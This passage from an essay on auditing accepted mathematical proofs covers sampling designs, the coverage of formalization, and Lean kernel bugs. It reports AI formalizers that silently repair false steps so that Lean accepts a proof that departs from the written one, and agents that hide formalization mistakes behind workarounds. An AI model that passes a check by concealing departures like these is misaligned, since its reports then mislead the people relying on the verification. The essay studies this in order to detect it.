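Drawing 58.8 and 10 proofs would cost 148.8 units, which happens to be almost the whole budget, so the numbers need hardly any scaling.

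Five of the 69 proofs are flawed, or 7.2%. But that isn't the estimate for the frame, because costly proofs make up a quarter of the frame and only about a seventh of the sample. Each stratum has to count according to its size in the frame:

0.75 × 5.1% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.8%

An auditor who had saved money by skipping the costly proofs would have reported 5.1%.

The 8.8% estimate has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, so its 95% range is very roughly 1.5% to 16%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the ten costly proofs, each of which represents ten proofs in the sampling frame. One more flawed proof among them would have raised the estimate by 2.5 points.

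Stratification also improves precision only slightly here. The same budget would cover a simple random sample of about 50 proofs, since the average proof takes 3 units. If the guessed rates are right, the expected standard error is 3.0 points for the simple sample and 2.8 for the stratified one. The better reason to stratify is to control the total amount of work. If 15 of the 50 proofs in a simple random sample happened to need a lot of work, the total would be 170 units, and the auditors would be tempted to drop the hardest ones.

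### Screening first

A two-stage design applies a low-effort check to every proof in the sampling frame and formalizes only a chosen subset in Lean. OSVerify is a plausible first stage. It caught about 60% of invalid research-level proofs and wrongly rejected 5% of valid ones. It may do worse on flaws that experts have already missed, which are presumably harder to see.

If 50 of 1,000 accepted proofs are flawed, a screen with those error rates would flag 30 of them and about 48 of the sound proofs, leaving 922 unflagged. Auditors who formalize all 78 flagged proofs and a random 100 of the others should expect to find the 30 flaws in the first group and about two in the second. Each proof in the random sample represents 9.22 unflagged proofs, so two flaws there represent about 18, and the estimated rate of flawed proofs is (30 + 18)/1,000, or 4.8%.

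The random 100 are easy to cut when money runs short, but cutting them would ruin the estimate. Without them, the auditors would know of 30 flaws but not of the other 20. If they are included, a poor screen makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the auditors know the exact chance that each proof had of being drawn.

The two-stage design is slightly more precise than a simple random sample of 178 proofs, with a standard error of about 1.3 points instead of 1.5. It would also find about 32 flaws, while the simple sample would find about nine. For anyone who wants to know which kinds of error experts miss, the extra flaws may be more useful than the extra precision.

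Risk-targeted designs concentrate on proofs that look suspicious, such as long ones, surprising ones, or ones that the experts accepted with low confidence. They find the most flaws for the money. But if the auditors formalize only suspicious proofs, they can't calculate a flaw rate for the whole frame, for the same reason that She and Wang's three faulty papers don't yield one. Financial auditors often make large invoices more likely to enter the sample than small ones, while leaving every invoice some chance, and a proof audit could do the same. It could give suspicious proofs a 50% chance of selection and ordinary ones 5%, then count each sampled ordinary proof ten times as heavily when estimating the flaw rate.

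A risk-targeted audit therefore suits someone who mainly wants to correct errors in the literature. For measuring how well experts check proofs, the two-stage design looks best if a decent screen is available. If not, a stratified sample is the simpler choice.

### Who could run it

Nobody seems to have published a pilot that formalizes randomly chosen proofs, or even a detailed proposal for one. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, calls most discussion of mathematical error rates "entirely anecdotal". *To Err Is Human* (2025) is the closest precedent. It ran an AI reviewer over a random sample of 2,500 machine-learning papers and counted an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, but it did not use Lean. Boldt wants everyone who reports a result obtained with an AI model to supply a formalization. That would catch many errors before publication, but it would measure expert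 checking only if the experts committed to a verdict before seeing the Lean version.

No organisation is an obvious host for an audit. Journals know when they accepted a paper and hold the referees' reports, but the audit would test their own work. The Lean FRO already maintains Comparator, a tool that checks whether a submitted Lean proof establishes exactly the agreed statement and uses only permitted axioms. With Comparator, auditors could accept Lean proofs from laboratories without trusting the laboratories. People would still have to compare the Lean proof with the written one.

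The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study could also host a registry, but it evidently can't force a company to fill one in. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes AGMAI as an independent panel that OpenAI formed to advise AI companies on their dealings with mathematics. AGMAI had urged those companies to disclose their prompts and computing costs. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI then published neither its prompts nor the computing time for individual problems.

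The safest arrangement would have journals and expert panels register proofs, a statistician with no stake in the outcome draw the sample, and a team with Lean experience formalize the selected proofs. Laboratories could donate computing time as long as they had no say over which proofs entered the sample. Renaissance Philanthropy's AI for Math Fund paid for the *Annals* dataset, and an audit of 59 proofs looks similar in scale.

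The formalizers would also need someone who can answer questions about the proof. Twelve mathematicians answered questions about their own work for Browning and colleagues. An AI-written manuscript may have no author who can explain what a vague sentence means, so the experts who accept it should agree, when they register it, to tell the formalizers how they read such sentences.

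## Proofs that are hard to formalize because the libraries lack their concepts

A random draw of accepted proofs will eventually include one that nobody can yet write in Lean. The main obstacle is usually the mathematics the proof assumes rather than its own argument. Anthropic notes that human proofs build on centuries of published work, of which only a "tiny fraction" has been formalized. How much we can learn from an audit therefore depends on its coverage, meaning the share of accepted proofs whose concepts and cited results are already in Lean libraries or can be added with a reasonable amount of work.

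### Missing definitions, missing theorems and folklore

Nobody can state a theorem in Lean until every object in it has been defined. In one of the LeanEval problems that Lean hosts, entrants have to define the Jacobian, an object that geometers attach to a curve. They then have to prove that their object has a group structure, the right dimension, and the property that distinguishes the Jacobian from other such objects. These proofs are needed because Lean would accept a wrong definition of the Jacobian, and every later theorem would then be about a different object.

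*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection of that name, reports that the collection's statements need 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. According to the formalizers' difficulty ratings, even the statement is a serious obstacle to formalization for more than a third of the recent *Annals* papers.

Other proofs establish simple statements but cite theorems that nobody has formalized. The unit-distance conjecture is about distances between points in the plane. Its AI-written disproof depends on class field theory, a part of number theory whose results take more than 100 pages to prove. Buzzard writes in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that formalizing the global half of that theory "seemed like a fantasy" in 2025.

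Folklore results are even harder to formalize, because specialists know them but no paper sets them out in a form that anyone could translate. The formalizer has to write the missing exposition first. Buzzard faced a similar problem with finite flat group schemes, which he needed for his Fermat project. He had two AI models write a single account of the theory from some classic papers, read it himself, and passed it to Logos, which makes a formalization tool. The next day, Logos told him that one of the claims was false and gave a counterexample. The models had misdescribed a standard construction, and Buzzard had missed the mistake. An auditor who found an error like this would have to check whether it came from the accepted proof or only from the new exposition.

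### Proving the cited theorem or assuming it

When a proof cites a theorem that Lean's libraries lack, the formalizer can either prove the theorem or assume it. People have done both for the unit-distance disproof. By May 26, 2026, the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the disproof, assuming a theorem it needs from class field theory. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version that assumed no unproved theorems. He had guided OpenAI's Sol model in formalizing the missing number theory.

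In Lean, the first kind of result looks like this:

```lean
theorem new_result (h : CitedTheorem) : Conclusion
```

The hypothesis `h` means that anyone who wants the conclusion must first supply a proof of the cited theorem. `#print axioms` won't reveal this because `h` is part of the statement and not an axiom, so readers have to look at the statement itself.

When a formalizer assumes a cited theorem instead of proving it, Lean still checks the new argument. If the formalizer has written out the theorem's conditions, Lean also checks that they hold wherever the argument uses it. But Lean won't detect an error in the cited theorem itself, and a false assumption can make any statement provable. For example, if someone assumes that a·x = a·y always implies x = y, then 0·0 = 0·1 gives 0 = 1, from which any statement follows.

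Roby's misquoted rule about divided powers shows how an audit could miss an error. If formalizers had assumed the rule as he wrote it in the later paper, Lean would not have flagged the mistake, but if they had copied it from the earlier paper, where he proved it correctly, the next step would not have followed. Auditors should therefore copy each assumed theorem from its original source.

With that precaution, assuming cited theorems seems a fair way to audit experts. Referees don't usually vouch for every paper in the bibliography, though they should notice when an author misquotes one. The resulting flaw rate would apply only to the new arguments, so auditors should count these proofs separately from those formalized without assumptions.

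According to Anthropic, Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem establishes several deep results, including theorems of Mazur, Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet, only in the special cases that the argument needs. This takes less work than proving them in full and still leaves nothing assumed, but anyone who later needs one of the full theorems will have to prove the general case.

### Is coverage shrinking?

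AI systems may be writing proofs in fields that Lean's libraries barely cover. If so, auditors could check a shrinking share of them. OpenAI's October release seems to support this. Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted problems instead and found Lean code for only 127 of 372, or 34%.

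Buzzard read thirty of the manuscripts, all related to his own area of number theory. Infobae (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. The wording leaves open whether that was one of the seven or one of the thirty. One of the seven wouldn't be very surprising, because if 42% of manuscripts have Lean proofs, a random seven will include at most one about 13% of the time. One of the thirty would mean that a far smaller share of manuscripts had Lean proofs in his area than in the rest.

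Even then, missing concepts might not be the reason. Number theory is one of the better-covered fields, and together with combinatorics it accounts for more than half of the statements in *Formal Conjectures*. OpenAI may not have formalized the other manuscripts yet, and it plans to add more formal proofs. A single release also can't show a decline, because that would take at least two measurements made in the same way.

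Evidence on what AI systems can formalize suggests that missing library concepts are becoming less of an obstacle. Until recently, Lean's libraries grew only as fast as volunteers could add to them. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich recalls software engineers who would spend a few weekend hours on one goal of a large formalization project. The figures below, from the Xena Project and Anthropic, show how much has changed.

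| Formalization | Who wrote it | Lines of Lean | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | its contributors | 2.3 million | nine years |
| Unit-distance disproof, nothing assumed | Sol, steered by Alexeev | 1.2 million | three weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 13 million | 11 days |
| Counterexample to a question of Grothendieck about group schemes | Claude Fable | 1,076 | four hours |
| Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes | agents on three Claude Max subscriptions | not given | three days |

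Line counts exaggerate the progress, since AI-written Lean is often long-winded and about 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof are generated boilerplate. But the libraries did lack theory that the proof needed. In April 2026, Buzzard was still setting out his team's next steps in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard, 2026), and Claude finished the formalization in August.

The Fermat run used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026) describes as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. One agent posted a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and then one of them proved it. The final tree contains 29,511 theorems. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. Because forecasts can be this wrong, auditors should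 date any verdict that a proof is too hard to formalize and try again later.

LeanEval's results cover many fields. Its leaderboard lists 264 problems as solved by Axiom Prover, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture and Milnor's exotic sphere, a seven-dimensional space that is topologically a sphere but has a different smooth structure. But LeanEval uses problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, "perhaps with a page or so of additional setup". The leaderboard is good evidence that AI systems can supply missing theorems, but much weaker evidence about fields where the definitions themselves are missing.

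The other limit is cost. The Fermat run used about six billion output tokens, which would cost $60,000 at $10 per million. At that price, one proof with deep dependencies would cost more than the $50,000 estimated earlier for auditing 59 ordinary ones. Later auditors may not save much by reusing the Fermat code, because it is not in a form that Mathlib would accept. But Buzzard thinks AI-written formalizations of this kind are now robust enough to build on.

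Formalization coverage is probably growing, at least where the libraries have the necessary definitions. AI systems may still be producing proofs faster than anyone formalizes them, and an audit has to deal with any backlog, whatever its cause.

### Why unformalized proofs stay in the count

Suppose auditors manage to formalize 42% of the proofs in their sampling frame and find no flaws. They can't report a flaw rate of zero, because they have learned nothing about the other 58%. The flaw rate for the whole frame is

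c·f + (1 − c)·g

where c is the share of proofs they formalized, f is the flaw rate among those, and g is the flaw rate among the rest. Here c is 0.42 and f is 0, but g could be anything from 0 to 1. So the overall rate lies anywhere between 0% and 58%. Without further assumptions, the range is always as wide as the share of proofs left unformalized.

Even that range is too narrow for the October manuscripts, because nobody seems to have published how many of OpenAI's 300 formalizations are faithful. If none are, the flaw rate of the written proofs could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

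Formalized and unformalized proofs are unlikely to be flawed equally often here, because a laboratory can repair whatever fails in Lean before publishing it. That makes it hard to justify the quickest way to narrow the range, which is to assume equal error rates. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks, because the three shared one sign error and 58% of all the manuscripts lacked Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some, possibly serious ones, and worries about the majority without Lean proofs.

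A more believable assumption compares proofs only within the same field. Here is an invented audit of 300 accepted proofs.

| Field | Accepted | Formalized | Flawed | Rate among formalized | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 100 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 2% to 22% |
| Number theory | 100 | 50 | 2 | 4% | 2% to 52% |
| Topology | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1% to 91% |
| All | 300 | 140 | 5 | 3.6% | 1.7% to 55% |

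The 3.6% mostly reflects combinatorics, which supplied 80 of the 140 formalized proofs. If the unformalized proofs in each field are flawed as often as the formalized ones in that field, the overall rate is 5.5%. If they are flawed twice as often, the overall rate is 9.3%. Both estimates depend heavily on one flawed topology proof.

Auditors can also replace assumptions with data by putting more effort into the hard cases. Suppose a sampling frame has 300 formalized proofs, all sound, and 419 unformalized ones. If auditors formalize a random 59 of the 419 and find them all sound, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of that group is flawed. That caps the rate for the whole frame at about 3%. They need to formalize all 59, because each proof they abandon widens the range again.

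A published flaw rate should therefore include its coverage, as in "5 flawed among 140 faithfully formalized, out of 300 accepted; possible range 1.7% to 55%". The auditors should also report the date, the number of proofs that depend on assumed theorems, the number they tried and abandoned, and the unit they counted. The unit matters because coverage of OpenAI's release was 42% by manuscript but 34% by problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives another figure, from a company representative who told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

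### When the Lean proof comes first

An audit of expert checking requires experts to have read the proof before Lean checks it. They could not do this with Alpöge's November release on the Riemann hypothesis, which consisted of about 175,000 Lean files and a four-page note. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he published no human-readable proof and said he was not yet expert in the parts that Claude had worked out.

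Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative used several independent checkers before certifying the proof. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

The remaining question was whether the theorem in the file was really the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched the theorem's statement to the one already in Mathlib. A statement that other people wrote and reviewed beforehand is much safer to rely on than one that arrives with the proof. *Formal Conjectures* describes how its existing statements were used in the same way to check AI-era announcements of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the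 Hopf problem.

As of early December, the certificate stands, but it covers only the classical hypothesis, not the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which Alpöge also claims. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award him its $1 million prize. The prize rules, as summarised in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years. Oxford mathematician James Maynard says no human yet fully understands the proof. Some reports mentioned a machine-written draft of 250,000 pages, but Alpöge has since apologised for a joke about that figure.

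Experts accepted this result because Lean had checked it, so there is no earlier judgement to test and no date from which to measure a lag. The case is therefore not evidence of how well experts check proofs, however secure the theorem is. Including it among the sound proofs in an audit would wrongly credit experts with having read the proof. They did judge that the Lean statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and a mistake in that judgement would be a misformalization.

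Alpöge intends to write up the argument. Experts could then accept a written version that contains errors, even though the theorem is true. But knowing that Lean had already verified the theorem might make them more forgiving of a step they couldn't follow. IBTimes Australia also mentions a rival human proof from the day of Alpöge's announcement, and readers of that proof have the same reason to be lenient. Auditors should analyse such cases separately.

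Lean proofs will probably become much more common. Anthropic already formalizes many of Claude's results while working out the proofs, and expects written proofs to be commonly accompanied by Lean versions. People would then rely on expert reading mainly for proofs that are hard to formalize, and the share of those later checked in Lean could fall even as Lean's libraries grow.

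## How to formalize a proof so that its flaws show

Lean can confirm a theorem even when its written proof is wrong, because a formalizer, human or AI, may replace a false step with a correct one without telling anyone. An audit that misses these silent repairs will count flawed proofs as sound.

### A false factorization that disappears

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, produced a silent repair on purpose. They began with a true statement: if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1. Then they wrote a bad proof of it, which claims that

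x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

and that both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1. Setting x = 0 refutes the factorization, since the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The remark about the factors is wrong too, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, meaning Lean accepts it without errors. The model returned a correct proof using the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who knew only that the file compiled would have assumed the written proof was correct.

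A faithful formalization keeps the author's step and lets it fail:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
  ring
```

The tactic `ring` proves identities that follow from the ordinary rules of algebra, and here it leaves the goal unproved. A failed tactic is only a hint, so the formalizer should go on to prove that the identity is false:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
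  intro h
  have h0 := h 0
  norm_num at h0
```

This proof assumes the identity for every x, sets x to 0, and derives 1 = −1. The auditor has a checked record of the defect and can repair the proof openly.

Silent repairs are a predictable result of how people usually run autoformalization. Bastounis and colleagues describe a loop in which an AI system drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, Lean checks the draft, and the system revises it until Lean accepts it. Nobody compares the Lean proof with the written one. If a step in the written proof is false, the system can finish only by departing from that proof. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to check the translation and compare it with the original.

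Some departures from the written proof are harmless. In another of their examples, the written proof shows that tr(A²) ≥ 0 for a real symmetric matrix A by first changing to a basis in which A is diagonal. GPT-6 Astra skipped the change of basis and wrote tr(A²) as the sum of the squares of A's entries, which is also correct.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether smooth solutions can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that they can, at least for a suitable smooth external force. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports that an internal model found the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it in 17 hours.

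The main theorem is probably stated correctly in Lean. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the statement already in that collection and changed only details such as imports and notation. But Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean code does not follow the written argument.

The first is Lemma 8.6, which is about undoing a derivative. It applies to a smooth function F with average zero on a two-dimensional torus (a square with opposite edges glued together). The lemma bounds the derivatives, up to order m, of the function N⁻¹F, whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. The paper's bound uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem needs order m + 5.

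Both numbers come from writing F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has r bounded derivatives, the wave at k has size at most about (1 + |k|)⁻ʳ. Undoing the derivative can enlarge it by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by another (1 + |k|)ᵐ. The total is about

(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺¹⁻ʳ

which is (1 + |k|)⁻³ when r = m + 4 and (1 + |k|)⁻⁴ when r = m + 5. In two dimensions, the sum over all k converges as long as the exponent is below −2, so both versions work. The Lean theorem assumes more about F and is therefore weaker, which means that it can't confirm the paper's bound. But the paper's bound looks right.

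The second mismatch is in a proof that two solutions must coincide, at a step that bounds a term involving the pressure. The paper's bound depends only on the local size of the difference between the two solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and there is no obvious way to derive one from the other. The paper cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a much easier special case, which requires an extra derivative. The formalizing model may have been avoiding a theorem that would have been laborious to prove in Lean.

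Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They also chose the two examples themselves, so we can't infer from them how much of the proof the Lean code follows. They expect to find substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, but have not examined it in the same detail.

OpenAI may never have meant to claim more. The repository's description, copied in codekk's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, refers to formalizations of "the results presented in" the papers, and those results need not include the proofs. Still, readers can't treat the Lean code as a check on these two steps. No one, including OpenAI, seems to have published a reply to the comparison.

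### A theorem about the limits of translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the least natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. They prove that when k is at least 9, no program can decide for every such polynomial whether n exists. This remains true even if the program can consult an oracle for the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. More elaborate definitions make the question harder without limit, and they sum this up by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem".

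Lean may not catch the missing number. One natural translation uses a Mathlib function that returns the least member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. For p = x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the set is empty. Lean then sets n to 0 and r to 1, and accepts the identity.

The theorem rules out only a program that handles every possible text, always answers and never makes a mistake. People can still translate particular proofs faithfully, just as programmers can prove that particular programs stop. An auditor also only has to decide whether the written proof shows that n exists, not whether n actually exists. Another Mathlib function, `Nat.find`, returns the least number with a given property but requires a proof that one exists. A formalizer who uses it will get stuck where the author left out that argument, and can log the gap.

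### Reviewing statements before anyone proves them

Nobody seems to have tested a complete protocol for exposing flaws in accepted proofs, but formalizers already use most of the parts. They should start from the exact version that the experts accepted. If the author sends a correction partway through, the formalizers should record it with its date and keep judging the original.

They then number every definition, lemma and explicit claim. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) did something similar for a whole textbook in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, giving each item an identifier that links it to its Lean version. They also marked by hand the assumptions that the book makes in passing, such as one that holds "in the rest of this section". AI agents often missed these because they read only the nearby text.

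Next, people should compare every Lean definition and statement with the text before anyone tries to prove them. Misformalizations are common enough to justify the work. Browning and colleagues counted 511 fixes in *Formal Conjectures*, about one for every seven statements. The collection's own paper gives 291 fixes among 7,559 statements, or about one for every 26, but that total includes 2,994 supporting statements such as sanity checks. The two sources evidently count differently. Neither figure is an error rate, because a statement can need several fixes and nobody knows how many errors remain.

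*Formal Conjectures* also sorts the 291 misformalizations by whether they come from the translation, from an informal text that leaves out a detail, or from an informal text that doesn't express what its author meant. The two most common types are translation errors and together make up 83% of the total. So when a Lean statement and a paper disagree, the auditor should suspect the Lean statement first.

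AI review alone doesn't seem to be enough to catch false statements. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalized a large part of statistical learning theory with Claude Opus 4.5 and found three false statements that had survived several rounds of the AI's own review. One used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve. A rectangle with its height taken at one end works if the curve only rises or only falls, but this curve could do both. Humans exposed all three errors by constructing counterexamples.

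In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues report that mainly other AI systems had checked these for faithfulness. Members of the Lean community objected. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent wrote that the material proved in an algebraic geometry book was exactly what Mathlib already had. These complaints are weak evidence about the whole collection, but they are a good reason not to accept a percentage that no human has checked.

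Besides reading, reviewers can prove easy special cases of a new definition, as *Formal Conjectures* does with 2,144 test statements, and have an AI prover look for counterexamples. They should also check that the hypotheses can all hold at once. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem whose hypotheses contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them. The paper's automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings across five collections of Lean problems and their variants, and certified 398 as real faults. Many of the variants are copies of one another, so these counts can't be turned into error rates.

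An unnecessary hypothesis is easier to miss, because the theorem stays true but covers fewer cases. Boris Alexeev used the AI prover Aristotle to prove Erdős Problem 124. The statement it worked from, in *Formal Conjectures*, included an unintended hypothesis, but the proof didn't need it. If the proof had used the hypothesis, Lean would still have accepted it, and the problem would have looked solved when it wasn't. A formalizer can check whether a proof needs a hypothesis by deleting the hypothesis and running the proof again.

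### Matching the proof step by step

Once the statements are settled, the formalizers match each claim in the written proof to a claim in Lean. They can reasonably count anything the author explicitly asserts as a claim. If they matched only the numbered lemmas, they could miss the false factorization, which could easily be inside the proof of a true lemma. They don't need to match every line of Lean, because many are small steps that no author would write down.

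The formalizers log every departure, along with the reason for it. For the examples from Bastounis and colleagues, the log might look like this:

| Written proof | Lean proof | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² | p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1) | written step disproved at x = 0, then repaired |
| changes basis to make A diagonal | sums the squares of A's entries | different argument, written step not yet tested |
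| bound using m + 4 derivatives | bound using m + 5 derivatives | weaker result, written bound not yet tested |
| pressure bound from a cited theorem | another bound, by another route | different result, written bound not yet tested |

Before an audit counts a proof as sound, the formalizers need to go back to any step marked "not yet tested" and try it as the author wrote it, even if they already have a better one. This may be tedious, but it is the main difference between auditing a proof and merely establishing a theorem. If they run out of time, they should record the proof as unfinished.

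A matching lemma also has to be used in the proof of the final theorem. Bastounis and colleagues found a second version of the pressure bound in OpenAI's code that compiles but apparently isn't used to prove the main result. An auditor who searched the files for a match could easily have found this version and marked the step as checked.

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that traces these dependencies to find the definitions and statements people must review to be sure that a Lean theorem has the right meaning. For a theorem about Brownian motion, it cut the list from 227 items to 14. It does this by dropping the lemmas used inside the proof, which helps someone who cares only about the theorem, but an audit of the written proof has to check those lemmas. Auditors can add each matched lemma as a further target, which makes the list longer again.

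A proof's authors should not be the ones to formalize it. They know what they meant, so they tend to read the step they intended instead of the one on the page, and they have little reason to publicize their own mistakes. For the same reason, an AI model shouldn't formalize its own proofs. OpenAI used one model to find the Navier–Stokes proof and another to formalize it, but an outside team would be more independent than a second model from the same company. Authors can still answer questions, as long as the answers go into the log.

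Formalizers who are paid only for files that compile can finish fastest by repairing any flaw without reporting it. The auditors should pay as much for a well-documented fault as for a completed proof. They can also include a few proofs with a known false step, like the cubic one, to check whether the formalizers report it.

### When a step won't go through

When the formalizer gets stuck on a step, someone has to determine why. The written step may be false, the Lean statement may be wrong, the library may lack something the proof needs, or the formalizer may not have found the right approach.

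Zhang and colleagues found three false statements, and in each case the AI agent had kept leaving a `sorry` in the proof and proposing ever larger rewrites. They recommend rechecking the statement when a `sorry` persists. Feng and colleagues had a similar experience with a rule of logic for proving that something holds for every object. Under this rule, a proof about one object y is enough, provided that y is arbitrary. Without that condition, someone could assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even. The textbook gives the condition at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Lean accepted the faulty rule, and the omission was noticed only when the agent repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem.

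The textbook was right in that case, so an auditor who blamed it for the stuck proof would have recorded a false alarm. Agents may also hide this kind of formalization mistake by building workarounds on top of it. Feng and colleagues had to undo chains of such workarounds, and their experts rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, assumptions and core theorems.

In another case, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a vague instruction to finish a proof with "a Fatou-type argument". Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits of integrals, requires nonnegative functions, but the function here, t·log t, is negative between 0 and 1. The argument works if one first adds a constant to the function. The agent succeeded on the fourth version of the instructions, which included this step. If a published proof used the same phrase, an auditor would have to decide whether a competent reader could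 be expected to supply the missing step.

At least two people should make such decisions, one who knows Lean and one who knows the field. They can try to prove the step's negation, look for a counterexample, and ask the experts who accepted the proof how they read the passage. If they can't settle the matter by an agreed deadline, they record it as unresolved.

Adjudicators make mistakes as well. Ammanamanchi and colleagues fault the Lean version of a textbook exercise about linear maps for omitting the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. They call the condition essential, but the result holds without it, so the Lean version is a valid generalization of the exercise. The proof needs only a complement to a given subspace, and every subspace has one if we assume the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's three standard axioms.

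### Checking with more than one kernel

All of this relies on the kernel, which can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI help, and it contained no `sorry`, but Lean accepted it only because of a bug in the official kernel. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes de Moura's account that Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on July 28 and the developers had a fix an hour later. The fault was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's underlying logic. An honest formalizer would be very unlikely to trigger it, but someone deliberately trying to deceive might.

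Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had since fixed. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because the relevant code is adapted from that kernel. Comparator did not protect users either. The release notes from Lean (2026) advised anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

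Another such bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, had been fixed on July 22 (Lean, 2026), and Carneiro reports that verifying Lean4Lean exposed one more. As AI models get better at finding these faults, more fixes will probably follow.

Auditors should check every finished proof with current versions of at least two kernels that don't share code, and record the version numbers. Several kernels are available, because Lean (2026) maintains a public site where anyone can submit one. Rechecking takes only computer time, and auditors can repeat it whenever a kernel fix comes out. Known kernel bugs are far rarer than misformalizations, so auditors should spend most of their own effort comparing the Lean code with the written proof.

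## How to grade the defects that formalization finds

Formalization turns up so many small discrepancies that a count of errors is not very informative. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, used AI agents to formalize a theorem from quantum complexity theory whose published proof is about a hundred pages long. They had 25 notes on places where the Lean version and the paper disagreed. Some turned out to be about mistakes in the Lean version. Others were about real mistakes in the paper, such as a coefficient of 40 that should have been 42, and a step that left an error term unchanged although the proposition it cited makes the term larger. The theorem held once they had tightened two of its conditions.

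An auditor needs to know how serious each defect is. Reporting only "25 errors" would make the proof sound like a failure, and reporting only "theorem confirmed" would hide that the proof did not work under its printed conditions.

### A seven-grade scale

No published scale seems to have been designed for auditing accepted proofs, so the one below is a proposal. Each proof gets the grade of its worst defect.

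| Grade | Defect | When to assign it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | notation or citation slip | the surrounding text makes the right reading obvious, and nothing else changes | a basis u₀, …, u_m that should stop at u_(m−1) |
| 2 | missing trivial assumption or edge case | the author never meant to cover the case, or one line settles it | ℓ ≥ 2 in the theorem of Frankston and his co-authors |
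| 3 | omitted step | a specialist can write it out within an hour, from standard results and without AI help | adding a constant to t·log t before using Fatou's lemma |
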